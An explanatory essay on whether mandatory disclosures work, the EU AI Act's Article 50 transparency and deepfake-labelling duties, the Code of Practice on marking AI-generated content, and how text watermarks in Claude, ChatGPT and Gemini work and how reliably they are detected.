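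Even a perfect notice works only if people are willing to read it. Chris Consumer, a character invented to show what the law expects, reads every disclosure he meets in a day: the warnings on his vitamins, the towing company's terms, a two-page form about his flu shot and a 2,023-word privacy notice from the pharmacy. This leaves him no time for his newspaper, and his decisions are no better. Real people skip the notices, and those who try to read them often lack the vocabulary or arithmetic to understand them. In one survey, fewer than 1% of patients knew the rating of their surgeon or hospital. Many people would rather have someone they trust recommend an option than study the choices themselves.

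Finally, Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that a useless notice does harm. It takes attention away from useful information, such as how to take a medicine properly. The cost of preparing it is hardest on small firms. Educated people benefit more from it than those who need help most. It can also help a company defend a harsh contract term. An American court may strike out such a term if the seller hid it, but a seller who handed over the required form can reply that nothing was hidden. Lawmakers who have passed a disclosure rule may also feel they have dealt with the problem and drop more effective measures.

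They conclude that disclosure will rarely succeed because so many things have to go right. They propose no single replacement, but consider ratings and expert advice more promising than raw information.

### Replies to the argument

Critics object to the choice of examples. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations where disclosure does seem to work. Their three main cases are loan terms, consent to medical treatment and contract small print, all of which involve complicated documents and unfamiliar decisions. They accept that very simple information can help, and mention Los Angeles restaurant grades. But they expect simple notices to grow, as food labels have with allergy warnings and country of origin.

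The evidence that simplicity helps is mixed. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman describe a field experiment in which a baseline letter about an American tax credit for low earners led 14% of recipients to claim it. A simpler letter raised that rate by 6 percentage points, and a more complicated one lowered it by 4. In another trial, some pensioners received a personal letter comparing the cost of their drug insurance plans, and 28% of them switched plans, against 17% of the comparison group. The letter cut predicted costs by about $100 a year per recipient. But in a laboratory experiment, replacing a long investment-fund prospectus with a short summary had no measurable effect on what people chose.

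Credit card disclosure falls in between. A 2009 US law made card companies show on each monthly bill how much interest a customer would save by clearing the debt in three years instead of making only the minimum payments. About three million borrowers changed their behaviour and saved roughly $24 each a year. The notice worked, but the total saving of $74 million was far less than the $20.8 billion a year in fees that customers saved under the whole law, which included other requirements. The reviewers' modest assessment is more persuasive because all three describe themselves as strong supporters of disclosure, and Sunstein promoted it as an official in the Obama administration.

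Unlike a "made with AI" label, the successful letters also included information on what people stood to gain and what to do about it.

Another reply is that disclosure can work by changing what companies do, even if the public ignores it. The reviewers say evidence from several fields suggests that companies react to disclosure more than customers do. After energy labels appeared, European appliance makers improved their products so much that regulators had to add A+ and A++ grades above the original A. The reviewers call this the "telltale heart effect", after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. They suspect that companies overestimate how closely anyone is reading. If so, the effect may fade once companies discover that few customers care. It can also be superficial. Fast-food chains in areas with calorie-labelling laws added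 healthier main dishes, but the average calorie count of their main dishes changed no differently than at chains elsewhere.

Some disclosures do have attentive readers, such as journalists, unions, rival firms or regulators. American rules on hazardous chemicals at work have more effect where a union can interpret the technical information for its members. When outsiders began using a public register to grade companies on their toxic emissions, those with poor grades later improved relative to companies with better grades or none.

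Ben-Shahar and Schneider anticipated this reply and were not convinced. They argue that consumer watchdogs can get most of the information they need without a mandate, and often rely on their own product tests. Companies can also offer better terms only to the few customers who read carefully. The cable company Comcast, for instance, let customers opt out of a clause that took away their right to sue, but only if they found the offer in the small print and replied within 30 days.

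This objection is strong when a watchdog can check the product directly, by reading a published contract or testing a toaster, but much weaker when only the discloser knows the fact. Nobody can measure a factory's yearly emissions by testing its products, and a journalist often cannot tell whether a realistic video was filmed or generated by AI. A mark that software can read would give the journalist evidence that careful viewing could not, even if every ordinary viewer ignored it.

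## The EU AI Act's transparency duties

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets four disclosure duties and splits them between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and an advertising agency that makes a commercial with it is a deployer. The client that ordered the commercial is neither, unless it also decided how the agency would use AI. Companies outside the EU have the same duties if they offer their systems there or expect people there to see the output.

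### Paragraph 1: telling people they are dealing with AI

Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty applies when the exchange is two-way, so it covers helpdesk chatbots, voice assistants, AI companions and bots on social networks, but not spam filters, recommendation systems or translation tools. It also does not cover a program that suggests replies to a human support agent, as long as the agent properly reviews and sends them. The European Commission warns that a company cannot escape the duty merely because a human could have stepped in.

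The main exemption is for interactions that are obviously artificial to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission limits it to cases with almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant sold only to professional developers or a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. Providers cannot rely on it where children, elderly people or people with disabilities may use the system and find it less obvious that they are dealing with AI, which rules out most chatbots open to the public. A second exemption covers systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, such as an AI undercover agent, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself as AI.

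A clause in the terms and conditions does not count as notice, nor does a general banner saying that the website's services use AI. Calling the program an "assistant" is too vague. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, and the Commission doesn't want providers to show so many notices that users stop noticing them. But it expects reminders from AI companions, systems that give financial or health advice, and systems that children use. A system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.

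### Paragraph 2: machine-readable marks

Providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made, so a mark does not comply unless a detector for it is available.

The technical solution must let people tell the system's output from other content (effectiveness). It must identify unaltered content accurately (reliability) and still do so after ordinary editing or a deliberate attack (robustness). It must also work across different companies' systems (interoperability). The Act requires these four qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost, the type of content and the state of the art.

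The duty does not apply to standard editing, to changes that do not substantially alter the input, or to systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The Commission treats removing red-eye, blurring a face and adding colour to a black-and-white photograph as minor changes, along with translation, even though a model generates every word of a translated text. Summarising an article, replacing a face or inserting a person into a photograph requires a mark.

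Some output is exempt from the duty, including single words, image captions, messages that only machines will read, and technical documents that stay among a few named professionals inside a company.

Open-source systems have no general exemption from the marking duty, but the duty applies to finished systems, not their components. A developer who publishes only a model's files therefore does not have to mark anything, though the Commission encourages it. Whoever turns the files into an application and puts it on the market becomes responsible for marking.

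### Paragraph 3: emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Deployers of an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. An emotion recognition system infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as their faces or voices. A biometric categorisation system uses such data to sort people into groups, for example by age or sex. The Commission's examples of how to inform people are a pop-up before a computer game that records players' emotions, and a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras estimate visitors' ages.

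The notice need not explain why the system is being used, although data protection law may require that separately. Systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime are exempt. This duty protects privacy and has little to do with whether content is authentic. Giving notice also does not make a system lawful. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools even if people are told about it.

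### Paragraph 4: labels on deepfakes and public-interest text

Deployers must visibly or audibly disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated or AI-manipulated. They cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools.

The Commission defines deepfakes broadly. Content can qualify even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It also doesn't have to show a celebrity, so a realistic picture that makes a product look better than it is can qualify. The deployer must consider everyone who is likely to see the content, so a video that would fool only the children in its audience may still need a label. Clearly unrealistic content, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, doesn't need one.

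Deployers must also label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. These include politics, health, the environment, consumer safety, and economic or cultural developments that people debate. For example, a weather service must label a storm warning that it generates with AI and posts without review. The duty doesn't cover a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

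Text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Deepfakes have no such exemption, so a newspaper must label a realistic AI-made picture of the town hall even if an editor has checked it carefully. Both labelling duties exempt uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

### Paragraph 5: how and when

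All of this information must be clear and distinguishable, meet accessibility law, and reach each person no later than their first interaction or exposure. A label in the opening seconds of a video is therefore not enough on its own if viewers are likely to join partway through.

The timing rule is hard to apply to hidden marks, which nobody sees on first exposure. The Commission therefore treats exposure as occurring when a person decides to check the content with a detector. People who never think to check learn nothing from the mark unless a platform reads it for them.

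### Five cases

Applied to five everyday examples, these rules require a visible label in only one.

| Content | Hidden mark from the provider | Visible label from the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted news article, fact-checked by an editor | Yes | No |
| Satirical deepfake of a politician | Yes | Yes, in a lighter form |
| Private person's deepfake on social media | Yes | No |
| Letter whose spelling AI has corrected | No | No |
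| AI-written source code | No | No |

An AI-generated news article is exempt from labelling only if someone has reviewed its substance. The European Commission requires at least fact-checking, so correcting the grammar is not enough. The publisher must also disclose who holds editorial responsibility. The exemption lapses if someone uses a chatbot to rewrite the article after it has been approved. The AI provider must still mark its system's output, even when the exemption applies, so a detector may flag an article as AI-generated although the newspaper had no duty to label it.

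Deployers must still disclose satirical deepfakes, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This lighter duty applies only if the satire is evident to the audience. The ordinary labelling rule applies to videos that both inform and entertain. An advertiser cannot claim the lighter duty for a synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a sponsored product.

The exemption for private individuals depends on a post's purpose, not its reach. Someone who deepfakes a footballer for fun doesn't have to label the video, even if millions watch it, but someone who regularly earns money from such videos is acting professionally and must label them. The duty therefore covers influencers with a steady income, though the 2024 check of influencers' advertising gives little reason to expect them all to comply.

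Correcting the spelling in a letter is standard editing, so the program's provider does not have to mark the result. If the program rephrases the letter and changes its style and structure, the provider must mark it. The letter still needs no label, because private correspondence is not published.

Source code is exempt from the marking duty because it is meant for computers, not people, to interpret. The exemption also covers comments that form part of the code, but presumably not a chatbot's separate prose explanation of it.

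### Platforms

A platform that only hosts other people's content is generally not a deployer, because it did not decide to use AI to make that content. It becomes a provider if it offers an image generator under its own name, and a deployer if it uses AI for its own marketing.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, places extra duties on very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must identify, assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate. One of the possible measures listed in the law is to mark realistic fakes prominently and give users an easy way to flag such content themselves, but a platform could choose a different measure if it dealt with the risk adequately.

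Unlike the AI Act, this provision covers fakes made with any tool, including ordinary photo-editing software. It also covers unlabelled deepfakes posted by private individuals, whom the AI Act does not require to label them. The hidden mark embedded by the generator's provider connects the two laws, because a platform can read it and show viewers a label even when the person who posted the video had no duty to add one. But marks are most likely to be lost on platforms, which are not required to preserve them.

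### Dates

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law known as the AI omnibus, delayed only the marking duty, and only for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026. An older chatbot that also generates images therefore had to identify itself as AI from 2 August, but its images could go unmarked until 2 December.

Nobody has to go back and mark content made before 2 August. For public-interest text, however, the publication date also matters, so an unreviewed article that a website generated in July and published in September needs a label.

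### What binds whom

Companies work from three documents, and only the Act is binding. The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of it, which the EU's Court of Justice may reject. The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of methods for complying with the marking and labelling duties. It does not cover chatbot notices or emotion recognition.

The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved only the content of the guidelines on the transparency duties, and stated that they would apply once the Commission had formally adopted them in all language versions. The duties thus began before the guidelines applied. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and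 offers them in 23 languages. The Commission has therefore probably adopted them formally, though the page gives no adoption date and has no Romanian version.

Adoption of the Commission's guidelines changes little in practice. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference. The guidelines are not binding, however, and this matters more where the Commission has interpreted the Act's wording broadly. The Act defines a deepfake as resembling "existing" people, objects, places or events. The Commission includes anyone who could plausibly exist, so an invented but realistic newsreader counts. A court might read "existing" literally, in which case invented newsreaders would need no label.

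The Code adds no duties, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, but it changes how a company proves that it complies. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate, so the authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it, though signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. A company that does not sign must justify its own methods, and the Commission notes that different national authorities will assess them case by case.

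### What the Code asks of providers

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) assumes that no single marking technique yet has all four qualities the Act requires (effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability). It therefore requires two layers of marking for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs: digitally signed metadata recording that AI made or altered the content, and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself.

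Each layer makes up for a weakness in the other. A screenshot loses the metadata, but the watermark should survive because it is part of the pixels. Metadata can hold more detail than a watermark. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Texts under 200 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) need no mark. Providers may also keep a log or digital fingerprint of their output, but neither is sufficient alone.

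Signatories also agree to keep existing metadata when a user uploads a marked file for editing, and to forbid users from removing it. They may not sell or promote tools designed to remove marks.

Each signatory must offer a free detector for its own marks. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a fee, but never regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or researchers. Companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts for now, because their results are less reliable. The detector must show which kind of mark it found, and the company must delete the uploaded content immediately afterwards. Forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in unmarked content, is optional because the drafters did not consider it mature enough.

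By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. Otherwise, a journalist with a suspicious photograph would have to try every company's detector. Under the Code, companies can adopt a common system that sends each query to the right detector, put an openly readable "signpost" in the content to identify the right detector, or build a shared detector.

Signatories test their marks under realistic conditions before releasing a system and regularly afterwards. They measure the detector's error rates on marked and unmarked content of varying length, size and subject, and repeat the measurements after changes such as cropping, compression, screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning. They must also test against deliberate attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto other content. For example, a forger could put an AI mark on a genuine photograph to discredit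 it.

### What the Code asks of deployers

A visual label must have the capital letters "AI" as its main element, unless national language law requires another abbreviation. Deployers can use a free EU icon, which comes in three variants, or design an equivalent. A sound recording normally opens with a short spoken disclaimer. Bontcheva and colleagues state that the label refers to the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

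They encourage but do not require deployers to say whether AI "generated" or "modified" the content, and what it changed. This is a weakness because, without the word "modified", an "AI" label on a real interview in which software altered one face can lead viewers to assume that AI made the whole item, a mistake that Helberger and colleagues describe.

### Who has signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, has 266. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the image company Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia.

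The list does not include xAI, Midjourney or ByteDance, which were also absent in September, or Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Stability AI and the voice company ElevenLabs. All of them are still subject to Article 50 if they offer generative systems in the EU, and some may mark their output well. But they have not committed to a free detector, two layers of marking or the February deadline. A shared way of finding watermarks is less useful if it finds nothing in Midjourney's pictures, because users may take "no mark found" to mean "not AI".

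The total also makes adoption by deployers look broader than it is. It separately counts seven local offices of the advertising network McCann and seven of Universal Media. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed only the providers' section.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

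Member states designate market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products comply with EU law, to enforce most of these duties. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It therefore oversees ChatGPT's marks and notices, while a national authority would deal with a shop that published an unlabelled deepfake. Anyone may complain to an authority, even if the content did not affect them.

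It is unclear how many member states had a working authority by early December 2026, or whether any authority had opened an investigation or imposed a penalty under Article 50. The Commission's November pages on the guidelines and the Code mention no cases, but they are not enforcement registers. Any cases about marking by the older, most widely used generators could hardly have progressed much, because the deadline for those generators passed only on 2 December.

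Deterrence depends partly on the chance of being caught, as it does with influencers' advertising. That chance is still unknown for Article 50, although the fine for breaching it is very large.

### Paperwork or a rising standard

A company may be able to satisfy these rules with documents instead of results. Of the four qualities, effectiveness is closest to the law's purpose, yet the Code gives it no numerical measure. Bontcheva and colleagues consider a solution effective when people can access and understand a detector's results, and they make panel studies optional. Companies must measure reliability and robustness, but they use internal benchmarks until common ones exist.

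When companies test watermarks on their own benchmarks, the results are hard to compare. Suppose one company crops 5% off each test image and its detector still finds the watermark in 99% of them, while another crops 40% and finds it in 85%. The second company may have the stronger watermark, but its results look worse. This gives companies a reason to choose easy tests.

The rest of the system also emphasises procedure. Authorities focus on whether signatories have carried out the Code's measures, and may reduce fines for those that have. The European Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's. The marking rules do not require anyone to find out whether fewer people were deceived.

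The defence relies on the words "as far as this is technically feasible", which can raise the standard even though they look like a loophole. The Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a company cannot plead that it lacks the skill or staff to do what others can. Providers must keep up as the state of the art advances. If watermarks that survive paraphrasing became accepted practice, a company with a weaker watermark could fall out of compliance without any change in the law. If the Act had set a fixed detection rate in 2024, companies would have had no reason to exceed it.

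This defence is sound as a reading of the law but optimistic about who sets the standard. The Commission defines the state of the art as accepted good practice in the field, excluding experimental research. The companies that sell AI generators largely determine that practice, and the law also lets them take cost into account. If none of them deploys a stronger mark, the standard may not rise.

Common benchmarks would reduce that control. The Code refers to future benchmarks endorsed by the AI Office, which signatories will help develop through a task force, but it sets no date for them. In the meantime, the test records have some value because authorities can demand them, along with access to the marks and detectors, and then run harder tests themselves. Whether the standard rises before the benchmarks are ready depends mostly on whether authorities do this.

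The defence also covers only hidden marks. The duty to label deepfakes does not mention the state of the art, so better evidence about which labels people notice and understand does not automatically change what deployers must do. Changing that would take a revision of the Code, which the AI Office is to review at least every two years, or a court ruling on what "clear and distinguishable" means.

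## Text watermarks in Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

A chatbot's reply can carry a mark only in its words. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a detector with the right key can find. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed the approach behind today's versions in 2022. Google DeepMind published its version, SynthID-Text, in 2024, and Google built it into Gemini the same year. Anthropic announced a version of SynthID-Text for Claude in August 2026, and OpenAI followed in October with a system called textGrain. Both companies cited the EU AI Act as the reason.

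### How the mark gets into the text

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally the model uses a random number to choose between them. A watermarked model instead uses a number computed from a secret key and the few preceding tokens. The choice still looks random to a reader, because the model may choose "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation.

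Anthropic compares text watermarking to a board game in which the players use successive digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays just as it would with a die, but someone who knows pi and has a list of the moves can work out afterwards that they came from its digits.

SynthID-Text makes each choice through a small tournament. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, analyse its simplest form, which has a single round:

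1. The model draws two candidate tokens independently, using its ordinary probabilities. Both draws may produce the same token.
2. The software combines the key, the preceding four tokens and each candidate to give that candidate a score of 0 or 1. Without the key, the score is as unpredictable as a coin toss.
3. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text. If the scores are equal, another keyed coin toss decides.

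The full system draws more candidates and plays several rounds, and extra rounds impose the key's preferences more strongly.

The detector recomputes the score of every token in the finished text from the key and the tokens before it, then averages the scores. In unmarked text, zeros and ones are equally common, so the average is close to 0.5. In marked text, ones are more common because tokens that scored one were more likely to be chosen during generation. The detector needs a passage, rather than a single word, that is long enough to distinguish this surplus of ones from chance.

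The size of the surplus depends on how much choice the model had. Delbianco and colleagues measure this with the collision probability, *C*, which is the chance that two independent draws produce the same token. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, then

*C* = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

Half the time, then, both candidates are the same word, the tournament has nothing to decide, and the token scores 1 with a probability of one half. The other half of the time the candidates differ, and the winner scores 1 unless both happened to score 0, which gives a probability of three quarters. The average score of marked text is therefore

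0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625.

For any value of *C*, the same reasoning gives an average of 1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4.

This formula shows why program code and short factual answers carry little signal. After "2 + 2 =" the model has one sensible continuation, so *C* is 1 and the average stays at 0.5. If one token in a line of code has a probability of 95% and its alternative has 5%, *C* is 0.905 and the average rises only to about 0.524. Anthropic likewise says that if Claude corrects only an essay's grammar and punctuation, the mark can exist only in the few words Claude changed.

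The tournament need not make the writing worse. In what researchers call the non-distortionary setting, each token wins exactly as often, over many different keys, as the model would have chosen it anyway. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes one side effect of this setting, which is that repeated answers to the same question become more alike with a single fixed key. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that shifts the model's probabilities. Anthropic says its watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which fits the non-distortionary setting, but outsiders can't inspect the configuration.

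### The 200-token rule

A detector needs a threshold above which it reports a mark. A low threshold catches more marked text but also flags more unmarked text. Delbianco and colleagues give a formula that keeps the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly reports as marked, at or below a chosen level α for a passage of *n* scored tokens:

threshold = 1/2 + √( ln(1/α) / 2*n* ).

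With α at 1%, the threshold is about 0.607 for 200 tokens and about 0.548 for 1,000. The longer passage has a lower threshold because random variation averages out over more tokens. An unedited passage averaging 0.625 exceeds both thresholds.

Now suppose that its author replaces 10% of the tokens in ordinary editing. Each score depends on five tokens, the scored token and the four before it, and changing any of them turns the score back into a coin toss. The chance that all five survive is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so replacing a tenth of the tokens destroys about four tenths of the evidence. The average falls to

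0.5 + 0.125 × 0.59 ≈ 0.574.

| | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at a 1% false-positive bound | 0.607 | 0.548 |
| Expected average, unedited | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Expected average, 10% of tokens replaced | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| Typical result after editing | Missed | Found |

Real passages vary around the average. Under the same assumptions, about 17% of the edited 200-token passages would exceed the threshold by chance, compared with about 95% of the edited 1,000-token passages. Even without editing, about three in ten of the short passages would fall below it. The formula is also cautious, since exact coin-toss statistics would allow a lower threshold of about 0.582 at 200 tokens, but the edited average is below that too.

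The Code of Practice exempts texts under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, from watermarking. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained in an interview that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and said the drafters discussed the threshold with the major providers (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The threshold therefore determines when a company must apply a mark, but doesn't guarantee that the mark can be detected afterwards.

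Expectations were higher when Google published its method. The security expert Schneier (2024), in *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text*, thought it looked "pretty good" because it was detectable in as few as 200 tokens. He also said the two hard problems were the amount of text required and robustness to later editing, and at 200 tokens each makes the other worse.

Delbianco and colleagues tested the combination by simulating a single-round watermark. Their detector could classify the evidence as supporting a mark, not supporting one, or inconclusive. When they replaced 10% of the tokens in marked documents of 200 tokens, the detector found the mark in only 24% and returned an inconclusive result for about two thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it found the mark in 90%. The simulated documents lacked the structure of real language and the edits were random substitutions, so the percentages are only a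 rough guide to commercial systems. But the conclusion that "a duty to mark is not a warranty of detectability" doesn't depend on those details, because short, edited texts leave less statistical evidence of a mark. Short texts, such as a single message or a product review, are also the ones people are most likely to argue about.

The simulation also showed two ways a company could overstate how well its watermark survives editing. One is to count only the scores that survive, as if the detector could pick them out. A real detector can't separate them from the scores that editing has ruined, which dilute the average. For 4,000-token documents, this method predicts that the watermark will survive the replacement of 36% of tokens, but the true limit is about 20%.

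A detector calibrated on clean text can miss most marked documents once they have been edited. Delbianco and colleagues set their detector to miss 10% of marked documents. When they replaced 15% of the tokens without recalibrating it, the detector missed between 80% and nearly 100%, and reported them as unmarked rather than inconclusive. An authority reading a company's own test results therefore needs to know which edits the company allowed for when calibrating its detector.

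### What the tests found

Nobody outside the companies can turn off Claude's or Gemini's watermark to compare text with and without it. Nemecek and colleagues instead tested Google's published SynthID-Text software, in its non-distortionary setting, on two publicly downloadable models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers gave each model 500 open-ended questions and collected three answers to each. One answer had the watermark, and the other two did not. One of the unmarked answers started from the same random seed as the watermarked one, which is the number that sets off a model's sequence of random choices, and the other started from a different seed. The researchers compared the two unmarked answers to measure how much a model's output varies between runs, so they could tell whether the watermark changed anything beyond that.

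The watermark did not reduce the quality of prose. It changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts a text, by 0.3% on both Gemma and Llama, while changing the random seed on Llama changed it by 1.5%. A separate AI judge compared marked and unmarked answers without being told which were marked. It rated most pairs as ties, and overall the marked answers won 50.1% of the time on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama.

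The researchers also set 364 programming problems and collected ten attempts at each. On Gemma, 61.8% of watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of unwatermarked programs. On Llama, the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%. The Llama gap is larger than chance would readily explain, and its margin of error extends slightly past the five percentage points that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The results give some support to users who feared that watermarking would make their code worse, but only for a small loss on one model.

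Google tested quality on far more text by serving watermarked answers to some Gemini users. Across about 20 million responses, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked answers. Google ran the comparison itself and reported only totals, but the result agrees with the independent test and with the mathematical prediction for the non-distortionary setting.

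At a 1% false-positive rate, Nemecek and colleagues found the mark in only 39% of 200-token prose passages on both models. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI figures for textGrain that are about twice as high at that length.

| Test, at a 1% false-positive rate | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text on Gemma, general prose | 39% | 59% |
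| SynthID-Text on Llama, general prose | 39% | 56% |
| textGrain on OpenAI's model, psychology text | About 80% | About 95% |

This doesn't establish that textGrain is the better watermark, because the tests used different models, subjects and detectors. Any watermark can be stronger when the model spreads its probabilities over more words. OpenAI's best-known figures are for psychology, where a writer has many ways to phrase a point, and it reported "substantially lower" detection for mathematics. Nemecek and colleagues used a plain average as their detector, although Google also supplies a trained one that may do better. OpenAI said that textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. It plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let outsiders run both watermarks on the same text.

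The watermark was almost undetectable in program code. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the detector scored 0.55 on Gemma's code and 0.57 on Llama's, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for prose. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The EU exempts source code from marking, which limits the effect on compliance. But the result suggests that watermarks would also be hard to detect in tables, forms and short factual answers, which have no general exemption.

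In OpenAI's results, detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed, far below the headline figures. The single-round model may explain the size of the drop. If each score depends on five tokens and a quarter of the tokens change, only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the scores remain intact. This explanation assumes that textGrain, like SynthID-Text, relies on neighbouring tokens.

Nemecek and colleagues also cite evaluations in which quality and detectability varied across 11 languages. The EU has 24 official languages, and no company has published detection rates for each of them. A watermark that works well in English might give an Estonian newspaper much weaker evidence that a text is AI-generated.

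### Where each company applies the mark

The three companies have made different choices about who receives marked text.

| Service | Where the mark applies | Default | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Worldwide, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft | On, with no opt-out | Approved organisations |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Eligible text in the EU | On | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
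| OpenAI's API | Worldwide, for selected models | Off unless the customer switches it on | As for ChatGPT |
| Gemini | Google's consumer products | On | No public checker for pasted text |

Anthropic has gone furthest in watermarking text. By early December 2026, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including many released before the law took effect. It warns that six older models may not carry the mark reliably in every configuration. Anthropic said in August that it was applying the mark worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

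In the weeks after 5 October, OpenAI began adding the textGrain watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, on both free and paid plans, but declined to make it a global default. Because Codex is a coding agent, much of its output is either exempt or hard to mark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

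In OpenAI's API, which other businesses use to build its models into their own products, the watermark is off by default, but customers anywhere can switch it on. OpenAI says this lets customers decide how to meet their own transparency obligations. It also means that one European shopping assistant could watermark its text while another running on the same OpenAI model does not. Anthropic's API customers can't choose whether their text is watermarked.

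Google has watermarked text the longest, starting with Gemini in 2024, but it has said little about how well detection works on Gemini's output. It is unclear whether Gemini users, or ChatGPT users in the EU, can turn the watermark off.

Even if every company watermarked all its output, rewriting the text would weaken or erase the watermark, and people could still use open models that don't add one.

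### The reaction to Claude's watermark

Gemini's watermark had attracted little public attention, but Anthropic's announcement caused an uproar. Nemecek and colleagues describe online discussions with thousands of participants and press reports of users cancelling their subscriptions. A program that claimed to remove the mark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Mike Masnick's Techdirt commentary *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) noted that people were upset even though Google appeared to have already been doing something similar. If so, Gemini's users had read watermarked text for about two years without complaining about the prose, which supports the claim that readers can't see the difference.

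Critics complained most loudly that watermarking must make writing and code worse because it interferes with word choice. Bontcheva and her fellow co-chair Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, both rejected this for all but very short texts. The tests on open models mostly support them, but do not settle the question for Claude because Anthropic has not released matched answers with and without the watermark.

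Some users suspected that the watermark identified them. Anthropic says that it carries no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation, and the published SynthID-Text method carries none either. But a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by seeing which key matched. The text would look no different, so outsiders could not confirm or refute Anthropic's denial. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this. Anthropic also says that the text contains no hidden characters. Users can check this themselves, and inspections so far support the claim.

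Some other critics said the watermark was useless because anyone could remove it, while others found it sinister because they thought nobody could. Nemecek and colleagues point out that both complaints appeared in the same discussions, though they can't both be true. Published research doesn't support either complaint in such absolute terms.

A more practical objection was that watermarks can mark text people wrote themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy, translate or format their own press releases could end up with an AI signature on them. Stan's *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026) objected that Claude's mark can flag proofread text, which the Act exempts, while a publisher can issue a fully AI-written article without a label.

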